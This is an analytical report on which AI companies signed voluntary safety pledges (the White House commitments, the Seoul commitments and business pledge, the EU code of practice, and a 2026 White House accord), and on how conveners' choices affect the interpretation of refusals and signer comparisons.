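Apple signed on 26 July 2024. By then, according to Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards*, it had unveiled a set of generative features called Apple Intelligence and arranged to build OpenAI's ChatGPT into its products. Wang and colleagues also place the signature after the launch of Apple Intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2024), the administration said Apple's commitment was "further cementing" the pledge as a cornerstone of responsible innovation. Tech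 Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024) described Apple as the latest company "to get in line".

The White House may have waited to approach Apple until it had a product to regulate, or Apple may have put off signing until it was about to launch that product and wanted the good publicity. The timing fits both explanations equally well. The first needs fewer assumptions, because the same rule, a generative product on the market or close to it, also accounts for Meta's exclusion in May 2023. But it remains an inference, so Apple is best recorded simply as a late signatory.

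### No known refusals

The official documents and press coverage discussed in this section name no company that declined a White House invitation. This is weak evidence that every invited company accepted, since neither the administration nor a company that declined would have gained much by announcing it. When officials would not confirm in July whether other companies would join, they may not have approached any others, or they may still have been negotiating.

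The White House seems likely to have negotiated with at least some of the eight companies that joined in September. Only 53 days separated the two announcements, and in that time the companies agreed to the commitments and the White House revised the text. Some of them may already have had the July text on 21 July and still been deciding. Their absence from the July list therefore doesn't show that they had refused, or that nobody had asked them.

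Hugging Face would be a good company to ask whether it was invited. It had worked with the White House on the DEF CON exercise in May 2023, alongside six companies that all signed by September. Its business depends on sharing model weights openly, and one of the eight promises was to protect unreleased weights. That promise did not forbid publishing weights, and Meta signed it in the same week that it released Llama 2. Hugging Face might have declined on principle, or officials might have assumed that it would decline and never asked.

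## How the UK and Korean governments assembled the Seoul list

Ten months after the first White House announcement, the British and South Korean governments published their own list of sixteen companies, nine of which had already signed the American commitments. Neither government said how it had chosen the companies or whether any had declined. Some evidence comes from the guest list of the summit Britain had held six months earlier, the governments' stated aims, and one researcher's account of approaches to Chinese companies.

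### The guests at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan it, wrote on X that it would have about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion (UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023)). The minister Paul Scully gave Parliament the same figure when an MP asked whether the Chinese genomics company BGI had been invited. He promised places for "companies at the cutting edge of frontier AI" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

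Two weeks before the summit, Byline Times (2023) reported that the government had chosen the attendees but not published the list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes a version dated 31 October, which lists 40 companies and related organisations. Half of them had headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The guests were a much broader group than Scully had described, and included Sony, the chip designer ARM, the security firm Trail of Bits and a trade association, techUK.

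All of these organisations had confirmed that they would attend, so the list leaves out any company that declined. Three weeks after the summit, an MP asked the government to publish both the invitation list and the attendance list (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). In January 2024, the government answered another MP by pointing to the organisations that had confirmed and promising a more detailed list of attendees, which would also leave out companies that declined (Streetguide, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024).

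Fourteen of the sixteen Seoul signatories had attended the UK's Bletchley summit, thirteen as industry guests and one, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, as an academic or civil society body. Only G42, also from Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu had not. About two-thirds of Bletchley's industry guests did not sign at Seoul, including Hugging Face, Databricks, Stability AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

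Some of this overlap would exist even if nobody had consulted the Bletchley list, since anyone choosing leading AI developers in 2024 would have included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Less obvious names, such as Cohere, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, are better evidence that officials worked from their existing contacts. Naver and Samsung are weaker evidence, because both are Korean and the co-host would have known them anyway. The UK government itself described the Seoul commitments as "building on Bletchley agreements with expanded list of signatories".

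### Regions and capability

The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the new list brought "better representation across the globe", and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak stressed how many parts of the world the companies came from. The press release also called the sixteen companies the most significant in AI worldwide, but an organiser choosing for regional spread will often pick different companies from one choosing for capability.

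Suppose eight developers are ranked by the strength of their models. The top five are American, the sixth is Chinese, the seventh French and the eighth Emirati. A convener with four places picks four American firms if it wants the strongest developers. If it wants four countries represented, it picks the strongest American firm and the Chinese, French and Emirati ones, leaving out four American firms with stronger models than those three.

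Nine of the sixteen signatories were American, two Korean, two Emirati, and one each Canadian, French and Chinese. The American share, 56%, was slightly higher than among Bletchley's industry guests. The conveners made the list international by adding one or two companies from each of five other countries. Of the seven signatories that had not signed the White House commitments, only xAI was American.

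Within North America, the conveners seem to have paid more attention to capability. All seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 also signed at Seoul, but only Cohere and IBM did so of the eight that joined that September. The other six had shown that they would sign a government pledge, and all but Adobe had been at Bletchley, so British officials knew them.

The most likely explanation is that the conveners did not invite most of the six because they did not consider them frontier developers, though IBM's inclusion on the list fits this less well. Some of the six may instead have declined, since the Seoul text required each company to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, which a business-software company might have thought excessive.

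The organisers were more flexible outside North America about what counted as a company. In 2023 British officials had grouped the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research centre that builds open models, with universities and charities, but they listed it among the companies in the list of Seoul participants.

The explanation for a company's absence therefore depends on where it was based. The conveners may have left out an American company because they did not consider it a frontier developer. They may have left out Aleph Alpha because Mistral already represented continental Europe, or Aleph Alpha may have declined an invitation.

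### Who did the asking

The British release gives two slightly different accounts of who led the effort. It states that the two governments "secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests that the governments recruited them. In the same release, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described the commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the governments. The companies may have negotiated the text, or Lee may have been crediting them out of politeness. Neither account gives the date when a company first saw a draft or identifies the officials who contacted it.

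The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) does not show whom the conveners asked to sign the safety commitments. It includes LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent, which did not sign, and omits Inflection AI and Zhipu, which did. The White House guest list of May 2023 has the same limitation.

A freedom of information request might produce that record. In 2024 someone used one to ask Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) how it had selected the guests for a follow-up conference on safety frameworks. DSIT replied that the main audience was the Seoul signatories, specifically the employees putting the commitments into practice. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the requester complained that the department had described the remaining guests without giving the criteria for choosing them. The exchange concerned a later event, but it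 shows that a place on the Seoul list brought an invitation to the next meeting.

No known public document lists the companies the two governments approached before Seoul, the criteria they used or the replies they received.

### xAI signs

xAI, which was absent from the White House list in 2023, makes a useful test because it got another chance with a different convener. When it attended Bletchley, it was less than four months old, and The Irish News (2023) still called it Elon Musk's "new start-up". Six months later it signed at Seoul. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said in the British release that the commitments showed major companies agreeing on basic standards and helped to lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

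This is evidence that the company's absence in 2023 was not due to a general objection to government safety pledges. It also makes it less likely that the company objected to the content of the White House text, since the Seoul text repeats nearly all of it.

xAI could still have objected to the convener. Musk was on poor terms with the Biden administration, whereas he and Sunak were due to hold a public conversation straight after Bletchley, so xAI's willingness to sign may have depended on which government was asking. xAI had also grown from an announcement into a working developer in the ten months between the lists, and its attitude may have changed as it grew.

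xAI's signature in Seoul therefore makes it more likely, though not certain, that nobody asked it to sign in July 2023, when the company was so new that its age alone could explain its absence. Whether a company looks like a holdout depends heavily on whom the organizers invite. If the British and Korean governments had reused the White House list, xAI would have been missing again in 2024, however willing it was to sign.

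### The Chinese developers

Zhipu, a start-up, was the only Chinese company on the May 2024 list. The best evidence about other Chinese companies is *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much the project needed support from the second-largest AI power. Singer wrote that the lack of Chinese signatories was "not necessarily due to lack of interest".

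Singer may have been well placed to know, since Carnegie took part in the summit and its president had endorsed the commitments in the British press release. But he did not name the companies, say how many there were, report their answers or explain how he knew. His account is evidence that some Chinese companies had a chance to sign, but not that any particular company refused.

Tencent is the strongest candidate for a company that was asked to sign and refused. It attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not sign, so the organisers had the opportunity to ask it. Alibaba also attended Bletchley but is not on the list of Seoul participants. That list may be incomplete, because Tencent is the only Chinese company on it, while the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentioned "top companies" in the Chinese delegation.

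| Company | Bletchley guest list, 2023 | Seoul participants list, 2024 | Seoul safety commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | No | No | May 2024 | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | No | February 2025 | Yes |
| 01.AI | No | No | February 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baidu | No | No | No | Yes |
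| Huawei | No | No | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

The Hindu reported that Tencent and Alibaba had both invested in Zhipu, one of the companies on the list. Both also backed MiniMax, which joined later. A start-up's pledge does not bind its investors, so these stakes do not make Tencent or Alibaba signatories.

The companies may have hesitated because of Beijing. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but the British government did not list it among the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministerial statement, although Chinese officials attended. A large Chinese company might not have wanted to go further than its government. Still, Zhipu signed the day before the ministers finished, so there was no absolute bar on Chinese companies signing. The organizers may also have started too late for a big company to get approval. Singer's wording suggests that they turned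 to China only in the run-up to the summit.

Seven months after the Seoul summit, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese consortium guided by the industry ministry, announced its own pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains the text and lists the first seventeen signatories. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) gives the companies' familiar names and counts most of the major Chinese developers among them. Sixteen of the seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, had not signed at Seoul.

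The signatories made six commitments. They would set up safety teams and manage risks throughout a model's life, test models before release with red-teaming experts, and protect training and user data. They would also secure AI infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of newer technologies such as AI agents. Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the text, because the two were so similar and sometimes used identical language.

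The Chinese text lacks the most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce. Companies do undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Singer suggested that Beijing might see such red lines as too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy. In July 2025, several Chinese research institutions released an expanded framework that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025).

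The December pledge therefore shows that these companies were willing to make public safety promises, but it is weak evidence of how they would have answered an invitation to Seoul. The industry ministry's backing gave them a reason to sign at home that they did not have in Korea, and the promises were easier to keep than the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek signed a safety pledge before its low-cost model made it famous in January 2025, so claims that it has never signed one are wrong.

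Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, signed neither pledge, and it is unknown whether anyone invited it to. Its chief executive evidently had some concern about the risks, since he spoke at a Beijing conference in June 2024 about the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", according to Concordia AI.

### A business pledge in the same city

On 22 May 2024, the day after the sixteen companies made their safety commitments, fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reported that Lee Jong-ho, the science and technology minister, joined company representatives for the announcement. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) quoted his description of the pledge as a voluntary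 commitment to "responsible AI development and benefit-sharing". Eight companies made both promises.

| Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both the safety commitments and the business pledge | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics |
| Safety commitments only | Amazon, G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
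| Business pledge only | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom |

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024) was easier to keep and broader, covering safety, innovation and inclusion. The companies promised to manage risks internally and work on watermarking, but also to keep investing in advanced models, help small firms, train young people and provide AI services for socially vulnerable groups. They did not promise to set risk thresholds or withhold a dangerous model.

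The six companies that signed only the business pledge knew about the safety commitments, because the pledge names those commitments. LG AI Research and SK Telecom had better access than the other four because they took part in the main summit, but there is no published evidence that anyone offered the safety text to any of the six.

The choice of companies again reflects the convener. Six of the fourteen business signatories were Korean, compared with two of the sixteen safety signatories. A Korean ministry that wanted to showcase the country's companies had good reason to include telecoms operators such as KT and SK Telecom, which might have seemed irrelevant to a frontier safety pledge. Adobe and Salesforce fit the same pattern, since both had joined the White House's broader September 2023 list but had not signed the Seoul safety commitments.

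Meta, Amazon, Mistral and xAI signed the safety commitments but not the business pledge. It would be odd to call them holdouts, because they may never have been invited to sign the pledge or may have considered the safety commitments enough. Cisco joined the business pledge on 13 August 2024, so the pledge remained open to at least one company after the summit.

### Four additions in February 2025

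The safety list grew on 7 February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.AI joined. In May 2024 the governments had issued a long press release quoting many of the signatories. This time MLex found the new names in an updated government document, and the British technology ministry did not respond to MLex's requests for comment. The UK government's page for the commitments does not show whether the governments approached the companies or the companies asked to join, and its summary and update log mention no procedure for applying.

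Officials may have approached the companies. All four names appeared on the Friday before the Paris summit opened, as they might if a convener had been gathering signatures for a deadline. Two of the four companies were Chinese, and the conveners had wanted more Chinese signatories since before Seoul. Ten days before the names appeared, Singer had publicly urged Chinese firms to join.

Other signs suggest that the four companies applied to join. If officials had spent months recruiting Nvidia, they would probably have announced its signing more prominently than in a line of an update log. Magic, a small Californian start-up, also had a reason to apply, since it had already published a safety policy and could gain recognition by signing. Officials could have collected applications over several months and added the names all at once. The change of British government in July 2024 might also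 explain the lack of publicity, because the new ministers had less reason to advertise a project that their predecessors had begun. The public evidence does not show whether the four applied or officials approached them.

Companies evidently did not need a published safety framework to join the list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list compiled after the additions, includes a policy from Magic but puts Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories that had not yet published one. The original signatories Zhipu, Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one either. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found later that year that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but the November 2025 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, credits Zhipu with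 one.

The additions showed that a company could still join nine months after the summit. After that, the continued absence of Alibaba and Tencent was somewhat better evidence that they had chosen not to sign, though they may not have known how to apply. The Future of Life Institute's index lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed" but does not record whether anyone had asked them to sign.

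## Refusing to sign, and attending without signing

Outsiders can rarely tell from the White House and Seoul lists whether an absent company refused to sign or was never invited. Refusals are easier to identify with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, because any developer within its scope could sign it. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Absences from the White House accord of September 2026 are much harder to interpret. Executives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where six other companies agreed to it, but neither company signed.

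### The European code

The code is a guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it after hearing from about a thousand participants, including developers, and the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Under its transparency chapter, a company documents how it built a model and what the model can do. Under its copyright chapter, a company agrees, among other things, to respect website owners' instructions not to collect their content. The safety and security chapter is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of those models promise to write a safety framework, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

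A company could join by sending the AI Office a signed form and didn't need an invitation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider was, broadly, any company that put a model on the EU market that was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and could generate language, images or video. An outsider can apply that rule without knowing about a company's private dealings with officials.

The Commission's first list of signatories, dated 1 August 2025, includes about two dozen companies that accepted all three chapters. Among them are OpenAI and Google, but also small firms such as Lawise and Open Hippo, which officials would not have thought to invite to a publicity event.

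| Position in August 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow and others |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Refused publicly | Meta |
| No signature, and no widely reported explanation | Alibaba, Apple, DeepSeek, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics and others |

On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the company had reviewed the code carefully and would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", he wrote. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than forty large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act, and he predicted that the over-reach would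 hold back frontier models in Europe.

Kaplan didn't list the measures he had in mind, so his second objection is hard to check, but it may have some basis. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and its preamble allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The code favours external testing much more strongly. Lawyers would have to judge whether that goes "far beyond" the Act. Either way, Meta counts as a refuser because it knew it could sign and decided not to.

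xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter. In the same statement it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This makes xAI a partial signatory, and an unusual one, since the chapter it accepted is by far the longest and has the code's costliest promises. A count of chapters (one out of three) would make xAI look more reluctant about safety than it was.

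Google signed the code despite having complaints much like Meta's. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. He also worried about departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets.

Whether a company counts as a holdout can depend on the date. On the day of Kaplan's post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. A list of holdouts compiled that day would have included Microsoft, but two weeks later the company was on the Commission's list of signatories.

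The companies that said nothing are harder to classify, even though the code was open for any of them to sign. Apple and Nvidia employ people who follow EU law closely, so they almost certainly knew about the code. DeepSeek and Alibaba probably did too, since both release models that Europeans can download and the code was in the news worldwide. No outsider can establish whether any of the four considered the code and turned it down. The Act exempts developers of openly released models from some documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, so a company like DeepSeek had less to gain from parts of the code.

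### Refusing a code that rests on a law

Signing the European code is one way to prove compliance with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show by "alternative adequate means" that it does, for example by comparing its own practices with the code and explaining the gaps.

The Commission gave companies reasons to sign the code. In its guidelines, it said that signatories could expect supervision focused on whether they kept to the code, and that it might take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

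For this reason, refusing to sign the code is weaker evidence about a company's safety practices than it looks. A developer might already do everything in the safety chapter, and its lawyers might still advise against signing. The Act is new, and courts will have to settle what its vaguer duties require. A company that signs the code accepts one reading of those duties in advance and would have trouble arguing later that the law required less. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty fits that concern, though a company that simply wanted fewer obligations could make the same complaint.

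Meta's refusal is good evidence that it objected strongly. It refused publicly while its main competitors signed, and it accepted the prospect of closer scrutiny from a regulator that could fine it billions of dollars. A company that doesn't sign an unenforceable pledge takes no comparable risk, so a missing signature could reflect a strong objection, a mild one, or a missed deadline.

Before its refusal, Meta had also signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024.

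### The drafting of the 2026 accord

Fourteen months after Kaplan's post, Mark Zuckerberg wrote a safety pledge himself, according to reports based on unnamed sources. Gold (2026) published the first report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, on the news site Semafor. Gold traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

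Stan (2026) relays in *Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg next spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump, then circulated a draft. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, and two of the five said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) describes Huang as helping to bring other AI companies on board.

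The text was drafted quickly. 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting, dates the dinner to 24 September, five days before the lunch. It reports that Zuckerberg, Johnson and Huang stayed in contact until the text was finished, and that Zuckerberg presented it to Trump and the other guests. The European code, by comparison, went through three public drafts over several months.

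Meta declined to comment to Politico, and neither Nvidia nor the White House had responded when 24h published its summary. The two newsrooms may also have relied on some of the same sources, including people who wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit. But their accounts agree on the main points, and Zuckerberg spoke outside the White House like someone promoting his own project, describing the accord as a first step for the whole industry.

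According to 24h, Politico reported that he had opposed an independent regulator in an August phone call with Trump. The regulator would have been modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the non-profit body that polices American stockbrokers. The accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Meta's objection to the European code and its sponsorship of the accord are therefore fairly consistent, because in both cases it resisted rules that an outside body would write and supervise.

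### The people at the table

Trump posted the seating plan for the lunch on Truth Social. The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump's AI luncheon reveals who has the President's ear* counted 34 places, including his own. *Chi si è seduto al tavolo di Trump con i boss dell'IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, names 33 people, and Stanciuc (2026) puts the number of guests at 31 in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*. Such small differences are normal for lists that reporters compile before or during an event. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) published theirs, *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, on the morning of the lunch.

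Fourteen of AGI's 33 names are politicians and officials. The other nineteen people came from seventeen companies, if Elon Musk's businesses count as one.

- Signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- Attended without signing: Altimeter Capital, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Exiger, Micron, Microsoft, Palantir, Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow and Social Capital.

Clearly, not everyone who attended was invited to sign. Altimeter and Social Capital are investment firms with no models to monitor. The administrator of NASA also attended, but a government agency would not be expected to appoint a board committee on AI safety. A company could also sign without its chief executive attending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, does not appear on the seating plan.

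Where executives sat predicts little about who signed. The Straits Times reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the strongest advocates of regulation, sat at the far end of the table, and he signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft sat between Vice President JD Vance and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, according to the Hindustan Times article *Sundar Pichai next to Musk, Nadella next to Bezos*, but did not sign.

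Financial Express' *Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* calls Nadella "notably absent" from the lunch. This is probably a mistake, perhaps a confusion with his absence from the signatures. Stan reports that he attended, as does Mint's *Why Trump's AI luncheon seating chart matters*, which drew on Associated Press material. His attendance matters for classifying Microsoft because, if he was there, he heard Zuckerberg present the final text, which the company might otherwise never have seen.

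### A competitor as convener

Several people helped convene the September 2026 accord. White House staff arranged the lunch, and Trump posted the signed document. Before that, two of the six signatories, Zuckerberg and Huang, did much of the asking. It seems that Zuckerberg decided who would see the draft and Huang canvassed for support. The White House is still best described as the convener, since it hosted the meeting, put its name on the document and later called the signatories back.

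The evidence of who received an offer is scattered. The administration that negotiated the 2023 commitments would have the complete file on them, if one exists. A complete file on the accord would have to include messages from Zuckerberg and Huang to other executives, which can't be obtained through freedom of information requests because they belong to private companies.

It is also unclear what a company would have been refusing, since it might accept outside audits but dislike signing a competitor's text. Zuckerberg's rivals had reason to be wary of his influence. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* cites people familiar with Meta who say the company is far more aggressive than many of its counterparts in building influence in Washington. Three years earlier, the White House had not thought Zuckerberg worth inviting to its first meeting of AI chief executives.

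But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all signed, and they compete with Meta at least as directly as Microsoft and Amazon do.

A competitor that writes a pledge also has a motive to favour itself. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the accord, argues that the accord is valuable to its signatories because of the line about eventually turning the measures into law. If Congress adopted this framework, the six companies would have written the rules and shown that they complied before anyone else had to. Open-model developers and smaller competitors would pay to build the same systems from scratch.

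Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, though it may never do so. If AI Central is right, it is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out, because they are incumbents with large compliance departments and would benefit from such a law about as much as the companies that signed.

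### Microsoft

The only indication that anyone approached Microsoft about the accord is a sentence in 24h, which says Huang worked to win the support of executives including Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Nadella. All but Nadella signed. If this is accurate, Microsoft had an opportunity to sign and did not take it.

This evidence is weak, though. 24h was summarising other outlets' articles from another language, and a writer doing that could easily add names from the guest list. "Support" might also have meant goodwill towards the idea, with no request for a signature. Microsoft does not seem to have explained publicly why its name is missing.

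Microsoft's record makes a general dislike of safety pledges unlikely. It signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the whole of the European code, and METR counts it among the companies with a published frontier safety policy. The accord is less demanding than any of these. By AI Central's count it is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already put several of its practices in place. Microsoft had already accepted supervision by the EU's AI Office, so the accord's burdens would probably not have deterred it.

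Microsoft might have objected to the accord's approach, which is to collect assurances from model providers. In a long post on X in October, Nadella argued that companies should treat powerful models as potential insider threats, assume from the start that they are compromised, and keep the ability to shut them down mid-task. According to the Financial Express, he thought that a business could not hand over this responsibility, whatever assurances a model's provider gave. Microsoft (2026) followed in November with an AI Transparency Initiative, in which it and more than forty other organisations, including Adobe, KPMG and Mastercard, are to develop open standards for tracing what models do.

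Nadella's principles could be those of a company that thought the accord inadequate, or equally those of a company that sells software for controlling AI models, as Microsoft does. They also include independent audits and disclosure of incidents, so he agrees with the signatories on some points. He used Trump's term "super intelligence" in the post, and was evidently not seeking a conflict with the White House.

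Another possible reason is lack of time. The accord commits a company to having an independent committee of its board, and five days is little time for a large public company to clear such a promise with its directors and lawyers. The lawyers may have worried in particular that failing to keep a public promise could count as deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was at the lunch, and the next day the agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Google, Meta and Nvidia are also large public companies, and they signed in time.

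On this evidence Microsoft was probably approached by someone, and it certainly didn't sign. Whether it refused is unproven.

### Amazon, Apple and the other guests

There is less evidence about Amazon. Bezos attended, but 24h does not list him among the people whose support Huang sought. The reports that Zuckerberg sent his draft to other executives don't establish that Amazon received it. Bezos is Amazon's founder and executive chairman, not its chief executive. He could surely have obtained a signature if he had wanted one, but he may have been there more as a famous businessman than as the person responsible for Amazon's models.

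Like Microsoft, Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 and accepted all of the European code. Both companies have large investments in a signatory, Microsoft in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and many of the most capable models they sell come from those two developers. Either company may have felt that the firms building the frontier models were the right ones to sign. But both also train their own models, and investing in a signatory doesn't commit the investor to anything.

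Apple was not at the lunch, according to Asianet Newsable, and no Apple executive is on AGI's list. It is unclear from these sources whether the White House invited Apple, whether Apple declined, or whether anyone sent it the draft. Apple is absent from the accord, as it was from the White House list in July 2023. It signed in 2024, which is a good reason not to treat the latest absence as a settled position.

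| Company | At the lunch | Evidence that it could have signed | Evidence that it decided against it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Second-hand report that Huang sought Nadella's support | None public | Probably approached; refusal unproven |
| Amazon | Yes | Attendance, and reports that a draft went to other executives | None public | Unknown |
| AMD, Broadcom, Micron | Yes | Attendance only | None public | Unknown; the text is aimed at developers of frontier models |
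| Palantir, ServiceNow, Palo Alto Networks, Exiger | Yes | Attendance only | None public | Unknown; mainly software companies |
| Altimeter Capital, Social Capital | Yes | None; they are investors | Not applicable | Ineligible |
| Apple | No | None | None public | Unknown; no sign of an invitation |
| IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI | No | None | None public | Unknown; no sign of an invitation |

The chipmakers are hard to classify because the accord has no entry rule. Its four layers of controls are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the controls do not appear to apply to the broader AI industry. That would seem to exclude AMD, Broadcom and Micron. Nvidia also makes most of its money from chips, but it signed. It has a better claim to belong than the other three because it trains models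 and had joined the Seoul commitments.

If all eleven companies that attended the lunch without signing had refused, the refusal rate would be 65% (11 of 17). A fairer group would be the eight attendees that had already signed at Seoul, which are the six signatories plus Microsoft and Amazon. Their refusal rate is 25% (2 of 8) if both Microsoft and Amazon refused, about 14% (1 of 7) if only Microsoft was invited to sign and refused, and zero if neither was invited.

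### Still six signatories in December

A company that had merely run out of time could have signed in October or November, but none appears to have done so. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (26 October 2026) still gave the number of companies as six. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories, and the White House named the same six, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

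The accord gained no known signatories in its first 65 days. This makes the short deadline a less convincing explanation for the absence of Microsoft and Amazon, because two months was more than enough time to read one page. In 2023 a second group of eight companies joined the White House commitments within 53 days of the first announcement, but the Biden administration seems to have sought them out. There is no sign that Trump's officials did the same or published a procedure for joining. The continued lack of new signatories is therefore modest evidence that Microsoft, at least, was content to stay out, and weak evidence about companies that may never have seen the draft.

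Joining has also become more demanding. In September, a company could have signed a page of general promises with no dates. At the December meeting, the six companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. A company that signed in mid-December would have about two weeks to find an auditor. The six also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, and aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

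## How selection distorts comparisons between signers and non-signers

Comparing companies that signed a pledge with those that did not can mislead researchers about whether the pledge works. If the convener picked companies that were already following the practices in the pledge, the signers will look better than the rest even if the pledge changed nothing. This difference is called a selection effect.

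Suppose a researcher scores ten developers out of 100 on their safety practices. Four score 80 and six score 40. A convener that wants a credible list invites the four, and they all sign. If none of the ten changes anything, the signers are still 40 points ahead a year later. If signing leads each of the four to improve by 5 points, the gap is 45. In both cases:

observed gap = effect of the pledge on signers + gap that would have existed anyway

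A researcher who scores the companies only after they sign can measure the total gap between signers and non-signers, but not how much of it existed before the pledge and how much the pledge caused. To separate the two, the researcher also needs scores from before the pledge, or some non-signers that resembled the signers at the start.

Companies' own decisions add to the effect, because an invited company is more likely to sign if it already meets the terms or can meet them cheaply. Selection can also make signers look worse. If a convener invites the companies with the worst records, those that sign may still behave worse than non-signers even though the pledge has improved their behavior.

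### Sixteen signatories and no outsiders

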